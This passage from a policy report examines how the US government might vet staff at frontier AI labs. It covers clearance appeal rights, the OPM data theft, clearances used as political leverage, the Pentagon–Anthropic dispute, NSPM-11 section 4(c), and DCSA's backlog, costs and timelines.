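Government records also contain little about people who take secrets from one American company to another. Mint notes that xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, and that OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files. This may be the most common kind of theft in the industry, since researchers change employers often. An FBI counterintelligence search would be unlikely to find such a person, though a call to a former employer might if its lawyers allowed staff to answer.

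Vetting is also weak against people whose views change after they are hired. A safety researcher might join a lab in good faith, decide two years later that its newest model is dangerous, and leak the training methods or sabotage a training run. Asking applicants about their views on AI risk wouldn't help much, because many of the most loyal employees also worry about it. A lab that rejected applicants with such worries would lose the people most likely to notice a real danger.

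When someone threatens an employee's family, the lab may depend on the employee to report it. Employees who expect to lose their jobs for reporting a threat will probably keep quiet, so labs should promise in advance to protect the pay and career of anyone who reports one while limiting their access.

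## What protects the people and companies being vetted?

Most people flagged by vetting are probably harmless, so they need a way to contest the result. Employees of defence contractors can do this when the government refuses them a clearance. Someone who failed one of the checks proposed for AI labs would have no comparable right unless Congress or an agency created one.

### Contesting a clearance decision

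The rights of contractors' staff grew out of the case of William Greene, the general manager of an aerospace company. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access to classified information because it suspected him of communist associations. He lost his $18,000 job and later worked as a draftsman for $4,400. He never learned who had informed on him. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Pentagon to put people out of work on the word of accusers they couldn't question. President Eisenhower responded with Executive Order 10865, which still governs these cases.

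If the government has doubts about clearing the researcher from Chengdu for the Pentagon contract, she receives a written statement of reasons and can reply under oath. Either she or the government can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), according to DOHA's *Overview*. She can bring a lawyer, present evidence and question people who gave information against her. If the concern is her parents, she might show that they are retired schoolteachers with no links to the Chinese government. If she loses, she can appeal to a board within DOHA. President Clinton's 1995 order also lets applicants request the documents behind a decision and requires the agency to supply them within 30 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *Due Process for Denying or Revoking Security Clearance* (2020).

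These rights have limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the head of a department can personally decide that national security rules out a hearing, and that decision is conclusive. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5220.6* (1992), the process also stops when the applicant no longer needs classified access, with exceptions such as when a hearing has begun or the government has already decided. If a lab moved an applicant to work that didn't require access as soon as the statement of reasons arrived, she might never get to answer it.

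Someone who won a security clearance hearing at DCSA may still face another. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that DCSA had been holding hearings itself and must now leave them to DOHA. DOHA will check whether people who lost at DCSA had a fair process. It will also review the cases that people won, and can hold a new hearing if it finds that an error probably harmed national security.

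### Why courts rarely step in

Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident submarine base in Washington state, lost his job because the Navy refused him a security clearance, according to the US Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled that the board could review the dismissal but not the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. A clearance decision predicts whether someone might give away secrets, and the court thought the agency responsible was best placed to make that prediction. Courts normally presume that agency decisions are reviewable, but the court said this presumption "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security", as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

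Officials have since used the case to claim very broad presidential powers. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) objects that the case was originally about what Congress intended in a statute. This suggests that Congress could provide for independent review in a law on vetting AI lab staff.

It is less settled whether courts can hear claims that a decision violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue such claims. But *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, a Yale Law Journal essay, reported that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had never heard a constitutional challenge to an individual clearance decision. The essay suggested this might soon change, because several of the city's judges seemed open to reconsidering the issue.

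*Egan* could also affect a check that doesn't end in a clearance. Mondaq's *Security-Clearance Decisions And Employment Claims In The Space And Defense Sectors* describes how Nathan Mowery claimed religious discrimination after the CIA stopped processing him for a post. Although the CIA said it hadn't formally denied him a clearance, the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dismissed his claims because the CIA had assessed whether he could protect classified information. An AI lab's weights aren't classified, so a court might treat a tailored investigation differently, but a rejected researcher couldn't rely on that.

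Courts may be more willing to insist on a procedure than to judge the decision itself. A Fourth Circuit panel has required the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let some officers who had worked on diversity programmes appeal their dismissals. The government wants the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

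### Port workers and the watchlist

Port workers can generally appeal a refusal further than people who apply for clearances. If TSA proposes to refuse a card, the applicant has 60 days to respond and can ask for the unclassified material behind the decision. Applicants can appeal if their criminal record is wrong, and can often ask for a waiver if it is accurate, for example by showing that they have reformed. An administrative law judge can review many of the refusals that TSA upholds, and a federal appeals court can review the final decision. The applicant doesn't see classified evidence at any stage.

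Watchlist errors are harder to correct. In 2005 police handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to board a flight in San Francisco. An FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly. The government resisted her lawsuit for about eight years before a judge ruled in 2014 that it had made a mistake and must correct its records.

Travellers can complain to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. For years it wouldn't tell anyone whether they were on a watchlist. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge found this unconstitutional for US citizens on the No Fly List. If citizens or permanent residents are denied boarding, the government now tells them whether they are on that list and, where possible, gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons.

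Later rulings were mixed. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit rejected a challenge to the wider watchlist because the travel delays and damage to reputation the plaintiffs described weren't enough to establish a constitutional violation. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that taking someone off the No Fly List doesn't end their lawsuit unless the government shows that it won't put them back for the same reasons. The redress programme deals with travel and wasn't designed for someone who loses a job over a match.

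### What a rejected lab employee could do

Suppose that the researcher works on commercial models instead, and DCSA's tailored investigation advises the lab not to give her access to the weights.

| Decision | Reasons | Who hears a challenge inside government | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance for contract work | Written statement | DOHA judge, then appeal board | Very narrow |
| Port worker's card | Written, without classified details | TSA, then often an administrative law judge | Available in a federal appeals court |
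| No Fly List | Sometimes a summary, for citizens and permanent residents | DHS redress programme | Available, but slow |
| Tailored investigation for a lab | None required | Nobody | Unclear |
| Database screening for a lab | None required | Nobody | Unclear |

A person vetted by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) could ask it for their file under the Privacy Act, subject to its exceptions, or sue the lab if they thought it had discriminated against them. If a private investigator had prepared the report, consumer-reporting law would normally give them a right to a copy, but that law probably doesn't cover DCSA.

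A rejected employee would find it difficult to sue the government because the lab formally made the decision. Since *Paul v. Davis* (1976), a person whose reputation is damaged by officials has had a right to a hearing only if she also lost something the law protects. DCSA could say it only gave advice, and the lab could say it relied on DCSA. If the law required her to pass vetting to do the job, she would have a stronger claim, because the government would have taken the job away, much as it did with Greene. A voluntary scheme therefore puts less pressure on labs but may leave rejected employees with fewer rights.

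### Is consent voluntary?

The proposals rely on consent, and signed consent would satisfy much of the law on sharing records. But an applicant who needs the job, and perhaps a visa that depends on it, would find it hard to refuse. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so if they all adopted the same check, refusing would mean giving up work at any of them.

Existing employees have even less choice than new applicants, who at least know the terms in advance. Someone who joined a lab three years ago, before it had any government vetting, may have unvested stock worth more than their salary. If the lab then asks them to list their relatives abroad and accept years of automated checks, they could lose a lot of money by refusing.

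Vetting can be acceptable even if people can't refuse it and keep their roles, just as airline pilots can't refuse medical examinations and keep flying. But because refusal has this consequence, signed consent can't replace fair procedures. Labs could make refusing easier by offering equivalent work without access to the weights and promising not to treat a refusal as evidence of guilt. They should also specify in the consent form which agency will search which records, and for how long.

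### What the 2015 theft revealed

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran most federal background investigations until DCSA took over in 2019. In 2015, OPM disclosed two data thefts that together affected about 22 million people. In the larger one, hackers took investigation records on 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners. In the other, hackers took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, many of whom were also affected by the larger theft. US officials blamed China, whose government denied responsibility.

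The stolen files contained completed clearance questionnaires, which asked about some psychiatric treatment, and in some cases interview notes. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. People can't change their fingerprints after a theft, and the stolen prints could expose an intelligence officer travelling under a false name.

A foreign intelligence service normally has to work out who has valuable access and what might persuade them to misuse it. A vetting file records much of this information. The researcher's file would contain her parents' address in Chengdu and show that she sends them money, which is what someone would need to threaten them. Another file might show that an engineer is hiding a gambling debt from his wife. No public evidence shows that China used the OPM files to recruit anyone, but a successful recruitment would probably be secret.

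Even a list of names would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. After the theft, the CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing. China might have been able to identify them by checking which of the embassy's diplomats were missing from the stolen files. At the hypothetical lab of 5,000 people, an intelligence service with a list of the 100 in the top tier would know whom to approach. DCSA should therefore store lab employees' job descriptions separately from their personal details, and send the lab as little of the file as possible.

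### Clearances as leverage over law firms and SentinelOne

A government that vets a company's staff also gains some power over the company. In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several law firms that had represented his opponents or hired people who had investigated him. The orders suspended lawyers' clearances, ended federal contracts and barred staff from federal buildings, according to AP (2026). In the order against Perkins Coie, Trump accused the firm of "dishonest and dangerous activity", partly because of its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. The Justice Department has also cited racial discrimination and national security risks at the firms.

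Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and four judges permanently blocked Trump's orders against them. However, at least nine other firms settled, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. They promised free legal work that the White House valued at nearly $1 billion in total. Some of the firms that sued said the sanctions would effectively have bankrupted them, so the others had good reason to settle rather than wait for a court ruling.

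The government appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer argued that courts couldn't review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November, when the firms' lawyer discussed a possible Supreme Court case (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

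The same court is considering the case of Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer who lost his clearance in March 2025. Zaid's lawyer says Zaid received no notice, investigation or chance to appeal. A judge restored the clearance in December 2025, according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, is a closer parallel to an AI lab. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, one of its executives, who had led CISA during the 2020 election. In his memorandum, Trump accused Krebs of suppressing conservative views and wrongly denying that the election was rigged. He also suspended the clearances of other SentinelOne staff pending a review, without alleging that they had done anything wrong. The company said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it didn't expect a material effect on its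 business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the government's actions. SentinelOne doesn't appear to have challenged the suspension in court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about contracts rather than clearances. In January the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

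The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military" (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The court called the government's record of its reasons "slim", and struck down one of the two designations along with the wider bans.

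In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation, made under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), two of the three judges accepted the Pentagon's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. They rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

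Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company can criticise the government and decline its business, but that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That would justify the Pentagon buying from someone else, but it is a much weaker reason to stop contractors using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company says the Pentagon acted "without any pre-designation process", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposes a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

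The dispute matters for vetting because NSPM-11, the memorandum that raises the possibility of help with vetting, also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the government uses their AI. A lab that accepted that help could therefore end up in a contract dispute with the same government that was checking its staff. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* notes that the memorandum allows limited waivers.

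No public evidence suggests that officials have used staff vetting against an AI lab, but they could do so by delaying investigations, without rejecting anyone. If the hypothetical lab needed 20 new investigations a year, delays could leave it with too few people allowed to maintain the servers. Under a voluntary scheme, the lab could give staff access before their investigations finished. Making vetting compulsory would remove that option, which would close a gap that spies could exploit but give officials more leverage over the lab.

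### Staff who report safety concerns

Lab employees are often the first to know that a model is dangerous or that a company has broken a promise. Vetting could make them less likely to speak up, even if nobody intended it to. An employee who gave internal test results to a journalist might worry that vetters would treat this as mishandling protected information at the next check. Someone who wanted to talk to the UK's AI Security Institute might first have to report the conversation as a foreign contact, perhaps to the manager they were complaining about.

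The lab could also misuse the system, because it supplies some of the information that the government considers. In *United States ex rel. Johnson v. Raytheon*, an engineer claimed that the company had retaliated for his complaints by reporting him to the Navy for security violations. A federal appeals court largely declined to examine the claim, because that would have required reviewing the Navy's decision to withdraw his access. A manager at an AI lab could similarly describe a troublesome safety researcher as "disgruntled", a recognised warning sign of an insider threat.

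Federal law bars officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for reports made through approved channels, although complaints about such retaliation mostly stay within the executive branch. The protection presumably wouldn't cover someone who fails a tailored investigation, since no clearance is involved. California's SB 53 bars the largest AI developers from punishing certain staff for reporting catastrophic risks, but it can't control a federal agency's decisions.

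Some employees who pose a real insider threat also have safety concerns. If such an employee copies the weights, investigators should be able to consider the copying, but not the employee's opinion of the lab or any report the employee made to a regulator.

### Safeguards and their costs

A law on vetting AI staff could borrow most of its safeguards from existing programmes.

- **Limited criteria.** The law would list what counts against someone, such as hidden payments from a foreign government or a history of stealing trade secrets. This would make decisions quicker. It would tell foreign services what to hide, but they can already read the criteria for clearances.
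- **Written reasons.** Anyone who failed would receive the unclassified facts and a general description of the rest. Officials would have to review each statement for secrets, which might take weeks, and a real agent would learn something about what the FBI knows. A senior official could approve exceptions, as in clearance cases.
- **Independent review.** DOHA already has judges with the right experience. A hearing could take months, so the lab should be able to keep the person away from the weights on full pay in the meantime. For secret evidence, Congress could copy Britain's special advocates, who are lawyers with clearances. They see the evidence and argue for the person, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. More people would then know the secret.
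- **Retention limits.** The agency might delete the detailed file two years after someone leaves and keep only the result. OPM's stolen records went back to at least 2000, so a limit like this would have protected many people. The cost is that investigators would have less to consult if a theft came to light later, and would have to start again if the person joined another lab.
- **A ban on political and whistleblowing grounds.** If someone showed that they had reported a safety problem shortly before failing, the agency would have to prove that it would have failed them anyway. It might have to show a judge secret evidence to do so. An insider who sensed an investigation could also file a complaint to slow it down, so the lab should still be able to limit their access while the case continues.

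These safeguards protect individuals, and SentinelOne's case suggests that companies need some too. The law could bar an agency from suspending vetting for everyone at a company because of a dispute with its management. It could also set a deadline for vetting decisions, perhaps 90 days, after which the lab could give an applicant supervised access. Some people would then start work before their vetting was finished, which is a security risk. A lab can reduce that risk by making sure that no one can copy the model weights on their own.

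Independent review is probably the most valuable of these protections, because without it nobody outside the agency can tell whether officials are following the other rules. It should also be manageable for the top tier, since at the error rates assumed earlier, a first round of checks on 100 people would wrongly flag about two.

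## What has the US government committed to, and could it deliver?

The US government has committed to forming security partnerships with AI companies, but not to vetting anyone. The commitment is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. Most of the memorandum is about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. Only one paragraph, section 4(c), deals with helping companies protect their technology.

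### What section 4(c) requires

Four officials had to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. They are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA has to work through its AI Security Center, which helps protect AI systems from foreign attackers.

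They must develop the partnerships, but they can choose what goes into them. The paragraph lists six things that partnerships "may include":

- sharing intelligence about threats
- staging joint attacks to test defences
- helping with personnel vetting
- supporting security research that companies can't do alone
- improving the security of data centres
- giving technical support like that given to defence contractors

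The officials could comply fully by sharing intelligence and testing defences, without ever checking a single employee.

"Assisting with personnel vetting" could also mean anything from DCSA investigating a lab's engineers to an official briefly advising the lab on its interview questions. Such advice would need no new law and could be useful, but it wouldn't include a search of government records.

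Section 7 limits the commitment further by requiring agencies to carry out the memorandum under existing law and with whatever money Congress has provided. A presidential memorandum directs how officials use the powers they already have, so it can't give DCSA a new power to investigate private employees or collect police records on them. The legal gaps in all three options therefore remain. Under Section 7, the memorandum also creates no enforceable rights, so a lab can't sue an agency for refusing to help, and a researcher who fails a check can't use the memorandum to demand a hearing.

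Vetting doesn't seem to have been a priority for the people who announced the memorandum. The White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions partnerships with willing companies but not vetting. Still, the memorandum goes further than the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told agencies to help developers deal with insider threats but didn't propose vetting the developers' staff.

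Some lab employees could get clearances under existing law. According to the fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. People who need classified information for that work can be put forward for clearances through the usual process. The memorandum also orders work to begin on a "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts who would help the government when needed, and some of them would presumably need clearances too. Neither route covers engineers who work only on commercial models.

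### What has happened since the deadline?

No agency appears to have publicly announced a partnership under section 4(c) that includes vetting. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the officials don't have to publish their agreements. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, and a lab might not want to reveal which of its staff the government is checking.

A full vetting programme would be harder to keep secret, because the Privacy Act generally requires an agency that sets up a new system of files on Americans to publish a notice describing it. A notice covering AI company employees would be better evidence of progress than another announcement about partnership, though an agency might argue that an existing notice already covers them.

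The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump and six technology companies signed, is voluntary. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could count staff vetting as an internal control, but those terms don't commit the government to helping with it.

### What has Congress done?

Congress's main provision on AI security works through Pentagon contracts. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI systems it buys. The standards must address insider threats, and the Pentagon can write them into contracts. This might push contractors to check their staff more carefully, but the section doesn't set up a government vetting service or apply to labs that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

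As introduced in the House in June 2025, the bipartisan Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. Part of the playbook would describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government environment, and the NSA would have to consider personnel vetting and clearance decisions for that project. Even if Congress enacted that text, the NSA still couldn't vet the staff of a commercial lab.

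The annual defence and intelligence bills are the most obvious place to add the missing authority, because Congress passes them nearly every year and they already deal with clearances. But another instruction to study insider threats would still leave DCSA without that authority.

### Does DCSA have the capacity?

If Congress provided the authority, DCSA would be the natural agency to investigate lab staff. It is already responsible for 85% of federal decisions on national security clearances, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

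Its backlog has shrunk from 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024, though it has started growing again. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform, puts it at 121,000 in the spring quarter of 2026, up from 101,000 in the previous quarter.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a higher figure for the same quarter, more than 152,000, and doesn't explain the difference. It attributes the growth partly to continuous vetting. When an automated check finds something, an investigator may have to follow it up, and the backlog of these follow-ups grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Requests from the military and other agencies also rose sharply.

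AI labs would add little to the backlog. If five labs each submitted 100 people for vetting, the 500 cases would equal about 0.4% of the smaller backlog figure. But lab staff would wait behind everyone else unless DCSA gave them priority.

The best guide to that wait is how long contractors' employees wait now. ClearanceJobs reports these averages, which DCSA officials presented to industry:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
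|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

At both levels, adjudicating a case takes longer than investigating it. In March 2026, a contractors' representative had already asked DCSA to explain the rising adjudication times, according to the meeting report of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where industry and government discuss protecting classified information.

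The delay is a good argument for tailored investigations. If the lab made the decision, it wouldn't have to wait for a DCSA adjudicator and could have the findings of a Top Secret-style investigation after about 117 days, instead of waiting 243 for a clearance. The lab would need some time to decide, but with perhaps 20 cases a year it shouldn't need four months.

Averages may understate the wait for AI researchers, however. The government used to report times only for the fastest 90% of cases and has just begun reporting all of them. In the spring quarter, the fastest 90% of initial high-risk investigations, the kind used for Top Secret, took an average of 67 days. The average for all cases was 82 days. The average for the slowest tenth must therefore have been about 217 days:

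(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217

The Performance Accountability Council doesn't identify who is in that slowest tenth. Those cases probably include many people who have lived abroad, because foreign records and references take longer to check. A lab with many foreign-born researchers should expect a higher than average proportion of slow cases.

### What would it cost the lab of 5,000 people?

DCSA (2025) lists the prices federal agencies pay for background investigations, and the current prices took effect on 1 October 2026. A Tier 5 investigation, used for Top Secret clearances, costs $5,890 without adjudication. A Tier 3 investigation, used for Secret clearances, costs $455. Interviews probably account for most of the difference.

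The list also includes a $74 screening for foreign risk, which is close to what a lab needs for its middle tier. DCSA developed this service after Congress told the Pentagon to centralise the screening of people with risky foreign ties who need access to Pentagon systems, buildings or information. DCSA also sells a version for foreign military students, so it has some experience of screening non-citizens. A lab could add checks of FBI investigative files ($24), fingerprints ($10) and immigration records ($6), which, with an $11 processing fee, would bring the price to $125 per person.

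For the hypothetical lab, the first year might cost this much:

| Tier | People | What DCSA would do | Price per person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List screening | 4,300 | Nothing, because the lab checks public lists itself | $0 | $0 |
| Review of foreign contacts | 600 | Foreign-risk screening and three record checks | $125 | $75,000 |
| Full investigation | 100 | Tier 5 investigation | $5,890 | $589,000 |
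| Full investigation, extra work abroad | 50 of the 100 | Enquiries in other countries | $990 | $49,500 |
| Full investigation, afterwards | 100 | Continuous vetting for a year | $83.40 | $8,340 |
| Total | | | | $721,840 |

If a fifth of the people in the top two tiers left or changed jobs each year, later years would cost about $151,000 each. The assumption that half the top tier needs enquiries abroad is a guess, but it makes little difference to the total.

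A lab can't order from this list directly, because customers need an interagency agreement, which a private company can't sign. DCSA also generally can't start work until it has a document committing the money. Unless DCSA gets authority to bill labs, a federal agency would have to order on the lab's behalf. DCSA aims to recover the full cost of each service, so it might charge more for a new one with few customers. Even at three times these prices, the first year would cost about $2.2 million.

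### How long would a new engineer wait?

Suppose the lab hires an engineer to maintain the servers that hold its model weights, and she submits her forms on 4 January 2027. At the average speed for contractors, DCSA would finish a Top Secret-style investigation around 1 May. If she also needed a Top Secret clearance, she would get it around 4 September.

Federal agencies can avoid this delay by letting someone start work after a preliminary check of their forms, their fingerprints and the records most likely to reveal a problem, while the full investigation continues. Preliminary vetting for high-risk jobs took an average of 24 days in the spring quarter, which would let the engineer start around 28 January. About 80% of federal workers who go through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision before starting. Both figures are approximate because the reporting is incomplete and agencies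 don't all measure the time in the same way.

The preliminary check would be useful to the lab mainly if it included the FBI's counterintelligence files. The engineer could then work alongside someone from the top tier until May. Otherwise, the lab would pay her for almost four months before she could do the job it hired her for.

If 20 new people entered the top tier each year and each investigation took 117 days, about six people would be waiting for their investigations to finish at any time. If the lab required a Top Secret clearance, about 13 would be waiting. The lab could do without six people by planning ahead, but if it had to do without 13 of its 100 most trusted people, managers might be tempted to grant access early.

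DCSA also offers federal agencies a faster "priority" Tier 5 investigation for $6,361, about 8% more than the standard price. Any lab would pay the extra $471. Even if every lab did, their investigations would be a tiny share of DCSA's work, so it seems reasonable for the government to offer them priority service. This would be harder to justify if DCSA had to delay military cases to provide it.

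### An unfinished computer system

DCSA is also partway through replacing the computer systems it uses for vetting. The Pentagon began work on the replacement, the National Background Investigation Services, in 2016, after the theft of the OPM files. GAO says the programme still lacks a reliable schedule. It expects this to keep affecting the programme's milestones, including the goal of finishing development in fiscal 2027.

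At a hearing in February 2026, members of Congress told DCSA that it needed a permanent director to finish the system (ClearanceJobs, 2026). The Pentagon announced one, Joseph Tonon, in May. DCSA has stopped selling most periodic reinvestigations and now relies on continuous vetting, but the Performance Accountability Council rates progress in that part of the reform as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

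Contractors' experience with alerts should worry labs more than the software delays. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting. Their employers complain that DCSA has no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that an open alert can stop someone from moving to a new project. DCSA sometimes contacts the employee first, and the company's security officer finds out later.

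That order would be dangerous at an AI lab, because an employee who learns that the government is asking questions could copy files the same afternoon. If the lab hears first, it can restrict the employee's access while DCSA investigates, but it needs to know whether the investigation will last a week or six months. An agreement between DCSA and a lab should therefore require DCSA to notify the lab's security officer first, except where the FBI needs secrecy, and should set a deadline for resolving alerts.

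DCSA could still run a small pilot without waiting for the new system, using its existing forms and a dedicated team to vet a few hundred lab employees. It probably shouldn't attempt a programme covering thousands of people at many AI companies until the new system works.

### Which agency should take the lead?

Labs would also need to know whom in government to contact. Mitch and colleagues interviewed people who found the number of government contact points confusing, and recommend that a single agency deal with AI labs. They mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, but think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work involving intelligence.

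Section 4(c) gives the job to four officials instead of one, and directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable". So a lab might get separate requests from the NSA and the Energy Department for the names of staff in its most sensitive roles, and each extra copy of that list would be another target for a foreign intelligence service.

| Agency | Relevant powers and experience | Records | Would labs trust it? |
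|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA | Investigates and clears contractors' staff | Past investigations, plus searches of other agencies' files | Familiar to contractors, but part of the Pentagon |
| FBI | Investigates people for federal jobs and pursues spies | Criminal histories and counterintelligence files | Already briefs companies, but researchers may fear that a check could become a criminal case |
| NSA | Must develop partnerships under section 4(c) | Foreign communications intelligence | Strong technical reputation, but part of the Pentagon |
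| Homeland Security | Screens port workers and sponsors some private-sector clearances | Immigration and travel records, and access to the watchlist | Experienced with private companies, but refused to screen chemical workers voluntarily |
| Energy Department | Runs its own clearance system and must develop partnerships under section 4(c) | Files on its own staff and contractors | Its national laboratories already work with AI companies |
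| CAISI | Works with developers on testing and standards, but doesn't vet their staff | None of the main vetting records | Close to the labs, but in the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June |

The FBI has the best records for this purpose, but it isn't one of the four bodies required to act under section 4(c). The memorandum is addressed to the FBI's director, but section 4(c) doesn't require the FBI to search its files on a lab's behalf. The FBI also has investigators, and in April 2026 it became the first agency approved to run background investigations under the government's new standards. If the four bodies want to offer labs more than advice, they need the FBI's agreement early.

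The Director of National Intelligence, who sets policy for vetting people in national security jobs, could propose which parts of that process to use for lab staff. The Director wouldn't need to deal with individual applicants.

Section 4(c) depends on companies being willing to participate, so they need to trust the government. Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court, so it could reasonably hesitate to give DCSA or the NSA a list of the people who can copy its weights. A lab in a contract dispute might also wonder whether the backlog was the real reason for a delayed investigation.

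Dividing the job among three agencies would probably work best. The FBI could search its counterintelligence files, DCSA could investigate the people with the most sensitive access, and a third agency could deal with the labs and handle complaints about delays. Of the officials named in section 4(c), the Energy Secretary seems best placed to take on the third role. His department knows how clearances work and has had less conflict with the labs than the Pentagon has. Its main weakness is that it has little experience vetting people at commercial software companies, so it would depend heavily on the FBI and DCSA.

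The NSA is the main alternative, because it knows more about how foreign services attack AI companies. It could still supply that intelligence if another office received employees' names. The president could assign these roles without waiting for Congress to authorise the full checks.
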